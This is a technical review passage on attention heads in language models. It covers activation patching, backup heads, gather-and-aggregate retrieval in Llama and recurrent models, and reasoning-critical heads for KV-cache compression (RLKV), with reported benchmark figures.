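Setting a head's output to zero can make the model fail for reasons unrelated to retrieval, because the later layers may never receive a zero output in normal use. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to substitute the head's average output. Both kinds of ablation also remove more than most compression methods would, since a head that loses its full cache usually keeps the recent tokens and can still do any work that needs only those.

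Activation patching is more selective. One runs the model on two texts that differ in a single respect, for example the original text and a copy in which Tom, not Yuki, lives next to the Eiffel Tower. Then one runs the altered text again, but replaces one head's output with its output on the original, and sees how far the answer moves from "Tom" back to "Yuki". If $\Delta$ is the logit of "Yuki" minus the logit of "Tom", the normalised effect of the head is

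$$\text{effect}(h) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}} - \Delta_{\text{altered}}}$$

The effect is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the original preference completely. With $\Delta$ at 4 on the original text, −4 on the altered text and −2 after the patch, it is 0.25. (HydraHead also uses patching to select its heads.)

The choice of texts determines what patching can find. Swapping Yuki for Tom reveals heads that carry the name, but not a head that connects the Eiffel Tower with Paris, because that connection is the same in both texts. To find that head, one would have to change the landmark.

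One can also patch in the other direction, inserting outputs from the altered text into a run on the original. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, restoring the answer shows that a head's output is sufficient in that setting, while breaking the answer shows that the output is necessary, and a head can pass one test and fail the other. Head C can help restore the answer, but the model can do without it because of the spare. The model does need head D, but if the altered text lacks the sentence about Yuki, restoring D's output does not restore the answer, because B has no sentence to find.

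### Indirect effects and spare heads

D affects the answer only through B, so its effect is entirely indirect. Logit-Contribution Scoring measures direct effects, so it would give D a score of zero. Ablation and ordinary patching measure the total effect. Path patching separates direct from indirect effects by sending the replaced output to only one chosen component, while everything else receives the original. If changing what B alone receives from D lowers the logit of "Yuki" as much as changing D's output everywhere, then D works through B.

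Gema and colleagues compared their scores with single-head patching in two models, using texts with the needle removed or scrambled as the altered version. The two methods shared only 2 of their top 10 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 of 10 in Gemma-3-12B. Indirect effects may explain part of this. It may also be that several heads do the same job, so no single one makes much difference. Gema and colleagues therefore treat the heads on their list as a group that the model needs, and do not claim that each one is important.

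The best-studied case of redundancy is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model prefers "Mary", and three heads do most of the copying of that name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the logit of "Mary" normally exceeds that of "John" by 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads that contribute little in the intact model take over. Removing the three main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

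Removing heads one at a time therefore underestimates the importance of main heads, because backups can take over, and of the backups, because they aren't needed while the main heads work. A conversion that chooses heads by single ablations, as Bick and colleagues do, could discard a main head and its backup together, since each looked dispensable while the other was present.

Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring how much a head's ablation effect grows after the main heads are ablated. Given a random backup head and a random other head, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method they tried that examines only the intact model. However, measuring this growth requires knowing the main heads first.

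Redundancy rarely hides a head completely. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that other components compensate for a removed head across model families and sizes, but only imperfectly. In the GPT-2 example, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the apparent compensation to two heads that are not backups. They normally lower the copied name's score, and they lower it less once the main heads are removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) likewise argues that this opposition is already present in the intact model. The distinction matters for compression because a head that only suppresses the right answer less cannot retrieve that answer.

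*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much patching one component at a time can miss in an idealised network. If the output is a polynomial of degree three in two components $x$ and $y$, three of its ten terms ($xy$, $x^2y$ and $xy^2$) involve both. With the simplest kind of connection, single patches cannot detect those three terms, or 30% of the total. With five components, the undetected share is 71.4%. Real networks needn't use all these interactions, so the figures only show how quickly that share can grow. Testing heads in groups could detect such interactions, but there are far too many possible groups to test them all.

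### What a fixed list can miss

All these methods average over many examples and produce one list per model. Lin and colleagues found that the set of copying heads changes from token to token, and they question whether a single list can be adequate. In Qwen3-8B, about 20 heads copy at a typical step, but 415 of the 1,152 heads copy at least once.

Lin and colleagues compare the heads active at each step with a fixed list using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. For Llama-3.1-8B and a list of 20 heads, the index averages 0.35. About 13 heads copy at a time, so roughly eight or nine of them are on the list. With a list of 100, the index drops to 0.12, and Lin and colleagues conclude that even longer lists leave the active heads largely uncovered.

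But the index falls as the list grows. If 13 heads are active and the list has 100, the index cannot exceed 0.13 even when all 13 are on the list. The reported value of 0.1236 implies that a list of 100 includes about 12 of the 13. So a fixed list of 100, a tenth of the heads, covers nearly all the copying in this test, while a list of 20 misses about a third of it. The longer list could take much more memory, though, because under grouped-query attention 100 query heads might require full caches for as many as 100 of the model's 256 KV heads.

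Well over a hundred heads that copied at some point would still be missing from the longer list. Each is needed rarely, if at all, but an average over many tokens is a poor guide to whether losing one would spoil a particular answer. Lin and colleagues tested whether other heads can take over when active ones are masked. As they masked more of the active heads in Llama-3.1-8B, between 4.5 and 7 heads from the fixed top 20 began copying in their place. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20.

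One response is to choose heads afresh at every step, and the model's internal state contains enough information to predict which ones will be active. Lin and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, using five heads to decide which parts of the text the model could read. Llama-3.1-8B answered 45.6% of questions exactly right with heads predicted at each step and 39.8% with a fixed set. Predicting heads helped by less than two percentage points in three other models, and in Llama-3.2-3B the fixed set did better, with 42.8% against 38.4%.

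Fixed lists of heads also carry over reasonably well to longer texts. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports that masking the heads found in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B at 8,000 tokens reduced accuracy on inputs of more than 100,000 tokens to zero for images and 9.1% for text. This happened even though the heads found at different text lengths only partly overlap.

### Strengthening heads instead of removing them

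If retrieval heads do this work, strengthening them should improve a model. Ma and Okazaki tested this by having a model answer ordinary chat prompts twice, once intact and once with its retrieval heads masked, and training it to prefer the intact answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average score on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks, rose from 46.40 to 48.68 at 128,000 tokens. When the rejected answers came from a model with other heads masked, the score reached only 47.19, so about two-thirds of the gain was specific to retrieval heads. The training examples averaged only a few hundred tokens, so the gain is less likely to have come from extra practice with long texts.

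The training also raised the copying scores of the masked heads by 0.051 on average and barely changed those of the other heads. In Qwen3-8B, where copying is spread over more heads, the gain was 0.89 points, and masking random heads worked slightly better.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DYSCO*, adjust a model's attention as it generates text, without changing its weights. At each step, their method, DySCO, averages the attention of the QRHeads, selects the tokens that receive the most, and increases the attention to those tokens in every head. They tested it on a task that requires following a route through a long list of links. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the QRHeads still ranked the correct link among the top 5%, although the amount of attention on it had shrunk.

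Amplifying that attention raised accuracy on whole routes from 19% to 33% at 16,000 tokens. When random heads chose the tokens, accuracy was 20%, so nearly all of this gain came from the choice of heads. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy rose only from 1% to 2%. On LongBench v2, a set of realistic long-text questions, the score at 64,000 tokens rose from 43.4 to 51.2, but it also rose to 47.0 with random heads. Since DySCO boosts the chosen tokens in every head, these gains show that the QRHeads often locate the right information, but not that they could use it to produce the answer without the other heads.

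## How several heads retrieve together by gathering and aggregating

Most of the tests described so far score each head separately, but even the Yuki example needed two heads, one to identify the landmark and another to fetch the name. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) argues that retrieval generally depends on two kinds of head working in sequence. A gather head condenses a short segment of text, such as one line of a list, into the vector at the segment's last token. In a later layer, an aggregate head reads those last tokens from a distance and brings the content of the relevant one to the position where the model writes its answer.

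### One line of a dictionary

Bick and colleagues use a synthetic test in which the model must memorise a dictionary with one entry per line. In one example, the entries are present:50, institute:0, scallops:84 and neuropsychiatry:67, and the prompt ends with "The value of the key 'scallops' is". If each word or number counts as one token, the third line has four tokens, including the colon and the line break.

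1. At "scallops", the vector holds the key. It can't hold the value, which comes later.
2. The same is true of the colon.
3. At "84", the vector holds the value. The key is now within reach, but some head still has to fetch it.
4. At the line break, the gather head attends to the whole line and writes both key and value into the residual stream.
5. At "is", the end of the prompt, the vector contains "scallops" from the question. The aggregate head looks for a match among the four line breaks, finds it at the third, and raises the logit of the 84 stored there.

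This resembles the induction pair, except that the lower head records a whole segment rather than just the previous token. In this example, the aggregate head would get no credit on the copying test of Wu and colleagues, because it attends to a line break while the model outputs "84".

Two-stage retrieval also occurs outside dictionaries. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) used causal interventions to trace how Gemma-2 2B infers a task from a few worked examples. Lower layers build a representation of each example, and higher layers combine these to identify the task. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025), which studies how models link words to the things they refer to, reports similar gather-and-aggregate patterns in several middle-layer heads.

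### Why a knowledge test depends on finding a letter

MMLU questions come with four options labelled A to D, and the model has to answer with a letter. Suppose the question asks for the central node of 802.11 wireless operations, and the options are WPA, Access Point, WAP and Access Port. A model may have learned in training that the answer is an access point, but it has to get the letter B from the prompt. According to Bick and colleagues, a gather head condenses each option, including its letter, into the line break that follows. An aggregate head then attends from the end of the prompt to the line break after the chosen option.

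Many other knowledge benchmarks avoid this step by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the full text of each answer. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) scored Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models on MMLU both ways. The 7-billion-parameter model got 26% with letters, which is about chance, and 32% with answer texts. The 70-billion-parameter model got 68% with letters and 65% with answer texts. On synthetic multiple-choice questions that required no knowledge, only the largest model beat chance. So the 7-billion-parameter model had some knowledge that didn't show up in its score with letters.

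Bick and colleagues found a similar contrast when they disabled 20 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Accuracy fell from 54.9% to 47.3% when they scored the answer texts, but from 84.3% to 49.3% in a chat version of the same questions, where the model had to write its answer.

### Pruning Llama until one head matters

To find the heads responsible, Bick and colleagues removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, starting at the top. The model's average score on six knowledge benchmarks declined steadily, but its MMLU score hardly changed until they removed layer 17 (counting from zero), when it collapsed. They therefore kept layers 0 to 17, about four billion parameters, and removed single layers from this smaller model. MMLU depended on both layer 16 and layer 17, while removing either one barely affected the knowledge benchmarks.

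Within those layers, head 22 of layer 16 gathers and head 24 of layer 17 aggregates. Bick and colleagues deleted the other 62 heads in the two layers but kept all 512 heads below them. The pruned model scored 66.3% on MMLU, close to the full model's 68.1%. It scored 24.4% without the gather head and 25.6% without the aggregate head.

The average on the knowledge benchmarks was about 39% in all these cases, compared with 68.5% for the full model. Guessing would give about 33%, since two of the six benchmarks offer two options and the others mostly four. Bick and colleagues' conclusion that MMLU mainly tests retrieval for the models they studied seems too strong. A model that could find letters perfectly but knew nothing would score only 25%, so the pruned model must have kept most of the knowledge that MMLU requires. Removing the top 14 layers may simply have made it bad at assigning probabilities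 to whole sentences, which is how the other benchmarks measure knowledge. The experiment does show that the model can't use this knowledge on MMLU without the letter-finding heads.

The collapse after losing one head also occurred only in the pruned model, which had few components left to compensate. In the full model, with a dictionary of 20 entries, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. The aggregate head mattered more as the dictionary grew.

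Bick and colleagues then ranked heads by how much each removal hurt on the dictionary test, and disabled the top ones together in several full models. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B and for Llamba-8B, a recurrent model distilled from it. (Llamba's training did not cover mathematics, so it has no GSM8K score.)

| Heads disabled | Llama: MMLU | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: knowledge | Llamba: MMLU | Llamba: knowledge |
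| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 68.1 | 27.3 | 68.5 | 60.7 | 69.1 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 21.7 | 67.1 | 59.6 | 68.8 |
| 20 | 38.1 | 9.4 | 64.8 | 59.0 | 68.6 |
| 30 | 38.7 | 7.8 | 64.4 | 58.1 | 68.2 |

Twenty heads, 2% of the total, thus account for most of Llama's MMLU score above chance. About 30% of that margin remains, and disabling ten more heads doesn't reduce it, so the model has some other way of choosing a letter. (The exact ranking is uncertain. The paper's list of the top 50 heads for Llama-3.1-8B includes neither of the two critical heads, and none of its entries has a number above 23, though the model has 32 heads per layer. The list may belong to a smaller Llama.)

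Independent evidence for the aggregate head comes from an unpruned model. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B, multiple-choice questions with a misleading passage that changed its answer from right to wrong. They patched in each head's output from a run without the passage. Of the 1,024 heads, head 24 of layer 17 had the largest effect, raising the probability of the right answer by 47 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the next head. Patching only this head's attention pattern, without changing the values it reads, still raised the probability by 42 points. The head mostly attends to the line breaks that end the options, and it passes on whichever option it attends to.

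Sun and colleagues also point out a difference between Llama and Chinchilla, whose heads Bick and colleagues treat as earlier examples of gather and aggregate heads. In Llama, the gather head prepares the material that the aggregate head will read. Chinchilla's letter-copying heads attend to the answer letters themselves. Each letter comes before the text of its option, so its vector can't contain that text. Other heads therefore bring information about the correct option to the end of the prompt, where it shapes the letter-copying heads' query.

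### Why recurrent models do this less sharply

A recurrent layer has no attention weights, but one can rewrite its output as if it had. If the layer multiplies its state by a forget factor $a_t$ at each step, then

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} w_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad w_{t,i} = a_{i+1}\, a_{i+2} \cdots a_t \,(q_t \cdot k_i)$$

The weights $w_{t,i}$ measure how much each earlier position contributes. Bick and colleagues examined them in Llamba-8B and in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a recurrent model trained from scratch, and found the same gather and aggregate roles. They then masked the weights in pruned versions of the models so that gather heads could combine tokens only within a segment and aggregate heads could read only the segments' last tokens. They report that this did not lower MMLU accuracy.

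But the patterns were blurrier than in Llama. Gather heads picked up tokens from outside the segment, and aggregate heads also read the neighbours of the line breaks. The formula suggests why. Suppose the dot product $q_t \cdot k_i$ is 1 for the right line break and 0.5 for three wrong ones, and that nothing has faded. The right one then gets 40% of the total weight. Making the query ten times as large doesn't change this share, because all four weights grow by the same factor. In a softmax head, scores of 10 and 5 would give the right line break 98%. The forget factors don't do much to separate adjacent positions, which differ by only one factor. Wang et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, identify a bias towards recent tokens and excessive smoothing as limits of these models. They improved the recall of distant tokens by fixing one channel of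 the state transition at one, so that it never fades, and another at zero.

Recurrent models seem to compensate by using more heads. In the pruned Llama, one aggregate head was enough to recover 98% of the original MMLU score. Llamba needed two to reach 95%, and Falcon-Mamba needed four of its much smaller units to reach 86%. Removing the gather head from the pruned Llamba lowered MMLU from 58.9% to 42.2%, still well above chance. The table shows the same redundancy in the full Llamba-8B, which barely lost accuracy on MMLU as its top heads were removed. The redundancy is less clear in other results. Llamba-3B lost ten points on MMLU when the first ten heads were removed. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, Llamba-8B's perplexity rose by 53%, compared with 22% for Llama-3.1-8B.

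### Putting attention back

If weak aggregation explains the gap between the two architectures, restoring attention in the right place should close much of it. Bick and colleagues separately trained a recurrent replacement for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B to match the original layer's output when given the same input. The model assembled from these replacements scored 64% on the knowledge benchmarks, compared with 69% for Llama, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with 67% for Llama.

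They then put back one original layer at a time, without further training. Most layers made little difference or lowered the score. Restoring layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 50%. Restoring only head 24 of that layer gave 44%, and adding head 27 gave 50%, so two attention heads recovered half of the 34-point gap. This is good evidence that aggregation is a weak point of the recurrent layers, although the other half of the gap remains unexplained.

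Wen et al. (2025) prove a related result in *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)*. Adding a single transformer layer to a recurrent network that reasons step by step lets it, in principle, solve every problem that has a polynomial-time solution. The proof shows that such a network can represent these solutions, but training may not find them.

Hybrid models trained from scratch appear to develop this division of labour without anyone designing it. Zamba2-7B has about six recurrent layers for each attention layer. Bick and colleagues stopped nine of its attention heads from reading anything at the last position of the prompt, where aggregation happens. The heads could still gather at every other position, and the recurrent layers were unchanged. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge benchmarks stayed at about 70%. So Zamba2 relies on attention for most of the aggregation. It is less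 clear which layers do the gathering, because the experiment left both kinds free to do it.

### An intact aggregate head with nothing to read

For anyone hoping to preserve retrieval by keeping a few heads, the most important result is that pruned Llama scored 24.4% without its gather head. The aggregate head still had its original weights and access to every earlier token, but the line breaks no longer contained the information it needed. The same problem may explain part of the half of the performance still missing in the recurrent version of Llama. Each replacement layer was trained on the original model's inputs, but in the assembled model, both these layers and the restored heads in layer 17 received the output of imperfect replacements.

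This mistake is more likely when heads are chosen by ablating them one at a time. On the 20-entry dictionary, removing the aggregate head lowered the score by about 24 points and removing the gather head lowered it by about 10, so a method that can keep only a few heads would drop the gather head first.

Gathering may also involve more than one head. When Sun and colleagues patched the attention output of whole layers at the option tokens, the layers that most influenced the answer were generally several layers below the aggregate head, and those just beneath it had much less influence. The experiment traced how a misleading passage makes an option more attractive, which is not quite the same as collecting the option's text, but it suggests that the preparation is spread over several layers.

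The query also needs preparation. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) studied questions about an object's colour and found that some heads carry words from the question to the end of the prompt, where later heads use them to find the answer. Preventing these heads from reading the question reduced accuracy to 35%, about chance for the three colours in the prompt. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers gave an accuracy of 49.9%. In a hybrid, recurrent layers have to do much of this preparation.

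Preserving a gather head doesn't have to take much compute, though. The masked models worked with gather heads that could read only their own segment, so a short sliding window might be enough when the segments are short. Only the aggregate head needs to read distant tokens.

### Whether a synthetic list exaggerates how few heads matter

Real documents rarely put each fact on its own line next to a unique key, so a dictionary may make retrieval look more concentrated in a few heads than it usually is. Even a single space in the prompt matters. Bick and colleagues ranked heads with prompts that ended directly after "is", and removing one head had a visible effect with 20 to 30 entries. When they added a space at the end, they needed much longer dictionaries to see similar effects. They suspect that the added space spreads the work over more heads. *Mixing Mechanisms* gives another reason for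 caution. Earlier research on short lists found that models retrieve an item by its position, but this mechanism becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists.

A dictionary test also selects for heads that look up exact matches, because the key in the question appears word for word in the list. Ma and colleagues found that heads which match the question's tokens can miss evidence that shares no tokens with the question. In one test, the model has to follow a value through a chain of variables, and matching tokens leads only to the first statement, which contains the value. In their later paper on distillation, Bick and colleagues acknowledge that multi-hop retrieval may depend on heads that the dictionary test doesn't find.

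The heads chosen with this test also matter on ordinary benchmarks. Disabling 20 of them in the full Llama-3.1-8B cut its GSM8K score by two-thirds and lowered its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 45.1% to 29.2%. Its scores on the knowledge benchmarks fell much less. A converted 1-billion-parameter Llama that kept only its top ten heads recovered 95% of the original's average on retrieval-heavy tasks. So the test finds heads that models need outside dictionary tasks, but this doesn't show that those heads are enough. Sun and colleagues' result can't settle this either, because a multiple-choice question is also a short list with one labelled item per line.

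## Heads that matter for reasoning

Disabling retrieval heads badly damages a model's written reasoning. Some researchers also refer to reasoning heads as a separate group, but they use the term for three different things.

The term "reasoning head" is used in three ways. Suppose Lena buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 8, and a model is asked how many she has left. It might write 3 × 12 = 36 and then 36 − 8 = 28. Before it can write the second step, some head has to retrieve the 36 from the first step and the 8 from the question. Some studies define a reasoning head as one that retrieves premises like these during a chain of thought. Others define it as one that helps to combine them, for instance by working out that "gives away" calls for subtraction. In work on compression, it is any head whose restriction degrades long answers, whatever its function.

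The meanings are easy to confuse. *AIR* (2025), a method for selecting training data, picks heads using a copying score like the one Wu and colleagues introduced, and calls them "reasoning-critical retrieval heads". The score measures only copying, so a high score doesn't show that a head does anything else that reasoning requires.

### Fetching premises while the model writes

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered short records about cities through long passages and asked models how many there were. When models answered directly, their retrieval heads spread attention over all the records. In passages of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy fell from 100% with three records to 0% with 20. When the models wrote out a chain of thought, they listed the records one by one, and certain heads attended mainly to the next record.

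To test whether the models depended on these heads, Shan and colleagues disabled the 128 in Qwen3-8B and the six in Gemma-4-E4B that did this most. Failures to list the next record rose by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 7 points when random heads in the same layers were disabled. This is good evidence for heads that fetch premises during a chain of thought, although the 128 disabled in Qwen3-8B are not a small set, at 11% of its heads.

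Besides fetching records, the models tracked their progress in the vectors at the end of each listed item. When Shan and colleagues replaced one item's vector with that of the following item, Qwen skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. Once the list was complete, Qwen no longer needed the original passage. Erasing its representations of the records left its accuracy at 97%, while erasing those of its own list reduced accuracy to 1%. A head that matters for reasoning may therefore need access to the model's own output more than to the user's input.

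Small retrieval errors also compound over long answers. If each of $N$ retrievals fails independently with probability $\gamma$, all of them succeed with probability $(1-\gamma)^N$. For 20 retrievals, this is 82% when $\gamma$ is 1% and 36% when $\gamma$ is 5%. A model with a 5% failure rate would score 95% on a needle test with a single retrieval, but would still get most of its 20-retrieval answers wrong.

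Retrieving premises can be harder for a model than reasoning from them. Ma and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on chains of five variable statements hidden in 128,000 tokens. The model scored 60.8 with its full cache and 35.8 with a 2,048-token memory selected by its retrieval heads, which miss the later statements of a chain. It scored 98.8 when the researchers made sure that the 2,048-token memory contained all five statements.

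Other heads attend to the model's own earlier reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. It found "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones that set out a plan, expressed doubt or checked a result, and seldom calculations. Disabling receiver heads lowered accuracy more than disabling random heads. However, the attention a sentence received from these heads correlated only weakly (0.22) with its measured effect on later sentences. The experiments suggest that receiver heads retrieve something useful, but they don't establish how the model uses it.

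### Combining facts in a single step

*A Implies B* (2024) uses a small logic problem to separate finding facts from combining them. In one version, the prompt gives two rules (A or B implies C, and D implies E) and three facts (A is true, B is false, D is true), and the model must determine the truth value of C. It writes a short proof, which should begin with A, the fact that settles the question. The experiment patches head activations as the model chooses that first word, using a second prompt in which the question is about E instead.

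In Gemma-2-9B, four groups of heads turned out to act in sequence. A typical head from each behaves as follows:

1. Head 11 of layer 19 finds the rule that ends in C, placing more than 85% of its attention on that conclusion.
2. Head 6 of layer 23 carries information about the rule to the position where the proof begins.
3. Head 12 of layer 26 places about 60% of its attention on the sentence that states the relevant fact.
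4. Head 9 of layer 30 places about 80% of its attention on the "A" in the facts, and the model writes "A".

The last head attends to the token that the model outputs, so it would score well on a copying test. This is more than copying, because whether the head attends to A or B depends on both the rule and the truth values, which the earlier heads supply. Much of the combining therefore happens in forming a later head's query. A list of copying heads might include the head that delivers the answer but omit the earlier heads that determine where it attends.

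Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-27B have similar groups of heads. But three-layer transformers trained only on this problem solved it almost perfectly without such a clear division of labour, so reasoning doesn't have to be organised this way.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to 11 rules of logic, with models answering true or false immediately. They describe heads that mark where one part of the problem ends, heads that move information within an expression, and heads that look up the value of a variable, which is a form of retrieval. They analysed only pairs of prompts with opposite answers where the model got both right. Qwen3-8B did so for 75% of pairs, but Llama-3.1-8B only for 38% and Mistral-7B for 35%. Random guessing would give 25%, so many of the correct answers from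 Llama and Mistral may have been luck.

Both studies examine a single prediction, before the model has written any reasoning. They provide evidence that some heads help combine facts, but they can't show that the same heads keep helping throughout an answer thousands of tokens long.

### Selecting heads by whether the answers survive

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* that DuoAttention, a compression method that keeps a full cache only for retrieval heads, did little harm to the ordinary chat version of Llama-3.1-8B but much more to its reasoning version. The two versions were almost equally good at a set of Python programming tasks before compression, so the difference in harm probably comes from the reasoning version's much longer answers.

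Their own method, RLKV, gives each KV head a gate $\alpha$ between zero and one, which mixes two kinds of attention:

$$o = \alpha\, o_{\text{full}} + (1 - \alpha)\, o_{\text{local}}$$

Full attention covers all earlier tokens. During training, local attention covers the first 128 tokens and the latest 256. The model's own weights stay fixed, so in Llama-3.1-8B there are only 256 numbers to learn.

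RLKV learns them by reinforcement learning. The model writes $G = 4$ answers to a mathematics problem, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$ for a correct final result. Training then adjusts the gates to maximise

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{N} |\alpha_h|, \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

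where $N$ is the number of KV heads and $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the new gates divided by its probability under the old ones. The first term makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, and the clipping stops any one update from going too far. If three answers are right and one is wrong, the right ones have an advantage $A_i$ of 0.58 each and the wrong one has −1.73.

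The second term, an L1 penalty, pushes every gate towards zero. If all four answers are right, none is better than the others, so only the penalty affects the gates. A gate therefore stays high only if lowering it leads to wrong answers.

As the penalty lowers the gates, the model makes more mistakes. Once nearly every answer is wrong, the rewards carry almost no information, but the penalty can keep lowering the gates. To prevent this collapse, Du and colleagues trained on 3,000 problems that the model could already solve. They also multiplied the penalty by $e^{\bar r} - 1$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. This factor is 1.72 when all answers are correct and about 1 when 70% are. They switched the penalty off when fewer than about 50% were correct.

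After training, RLKV ranks the KV heads by their gates and keeps a full cache for the top $k$. The rest store only the first 16 tokens and the latest 64. Training took 22 to 40 GPU-hours per model.

### How much of the cache can go

Du and colleagues tested Qwen-3-4B-Thinking and versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Math500 has competition problems of mixed difficulty, AIME24 has 30 harder ones, and MBPP has Python tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Each column is for a different share of KV heads that lost their full cache.

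| Model | Test | None | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-R1 | GSM8K | 89.1 | 89.2 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 47.4 |
| | Math500 | 83.0 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 78.0 | 49.6 |
| | AIME24 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| | MBPP | 62.6 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 51.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-R1 | GSM8K | 89.1 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 83.1 | 7.7 |
| | Math500 | 87.8 | 89.0 | 86.0 | 71.4 | 15.8 |
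| | AIME24 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| | MBPP | 63.2 | 63.2 | 56.8 | 40.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | GSM8K | 95.1 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 90.8 | 18.7 |
| | Math500 | 77.6 | 77.8 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 13.2 |
| | AIME24 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| | MBPP | 81.2 | 82.4 | 81.0 | 55.2 | 1.0 |

They describe the method as nearly lossless at cache reductions of 20% to 60%, depending on the model and the task, where "nearly lossless" includes losses of up to 2.7 points. Ten of the twelve rows meet that standard at a 40% reduction, but only one does at 60% (Qwen-3-4B-Thinking on Math500), and every score falls sharply at 80%. The apparent gains on AIME24 amount to one or two problems.

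These figures do not fit well with the idea that reasoning depends on only a few heads. At a 40% reduction, 154 of Llama's 256 KV heads still have a full cache, whereas only a few per cent of query heads pass the copying test. Grouped-query attention may explain part of the difference. If one in five query heads, scattered at random, needed distant text, 59% of Llama's KV heads would serve at least one. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where seven query heads share each KV head, the share would be 79%. Du and colleagues also attribute that model's lower tolerance for cache reduction to its larger groups. The number of query heads that matter could therefore still be fairly small.

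The window in these tests was also very short, less than a quarter the length of the one used to train the gates. In a separate run on Math500, Llama scored 80.8 with its full cache. With 60% of KV heads compressed, it scored 75.0 when those heads kept 80 tokens each and 80.4 when they kept 160. With 80% compressed, it scored 40.6 with 80 tokens per head and 64.6 with 320. So part of the collapse comes from heads that need to look back only a few hundred tokens.

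The selected heads were also useful on much longer texts than those used in training, which had at most 8,192 tokens. On 400 questions from LongReason, with about 70,000 tokens in total for each, Llama scored 49.25% with a full cache, 52.5% with 40% of KV heads compressed and 45.25% with 60%. The corresponding scores for Qwen-3-4B-Thinking were 70.25%, 68.25% and 58.25%. At 80%, they fell to 15% and 3%. DuoAttention did worse than RLKV in both models at 40% and above, with 35.25% for Llama at a 60% reduction. (Du and colleagues left out Qwen-2.5-7B, which answered only 0.5% of the questions correctly even with its full cache.)

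The speed tests used Llama and Math500, on a single A100 graphics card with 40 GB of memory. The smaller cache let the card process up to 375 requests at once instead of 150. Processing was 1.19 times as fast at a 20% reduction in cache size, 1.56 times at 40% and 2.06 times at 60%. Accuracy was practically unchanged at a 40% reduction (79.6%, compared with 79.4% for the full cache) but fell to 73.8% at 60%.

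### Overlong answers, loops and wrong results

Du and colleagues tested whether RLKV's heads differ from retrieval heads by compressing the cache of each set separately, starting with the highest-ranked heads. They took the retrieval heads from DuoAttention, which identifies them with a synthetic recall task. In Llama and Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy fell much faster when they compressed the cache of RLKV's heads than when they compressed that of retrieval heads or random heads.

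Qwen-3-4B-Thinking was about equally sensitive to both sets of heads, so the separation does not hold for every model. RLKV preserved more accuracy than DuoAttention on some tests with this model, scoring 75.6% against 53.8% on Math500 at a 60% reduction. But KVZip, which selects heads by how much they help to reconstruct the context and isn't designed for reasoning, scored 71.2% on that test. On MBPP, KVZip scored 63.8% and RLKV 55.2%.

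Compressing the two kinds of heads also caused different failures. Du and colleagues examined problems that the models had solved with a full cache. Compressing retrieval heads mainly led to fluent answers that reached the length limit without a result, while compressing the reasoning-critical heads mainly led to repetition and wrong answers. In one case, a model repeatedly wrote that 1111 is 7 × 11 × 13, which equals 1001.

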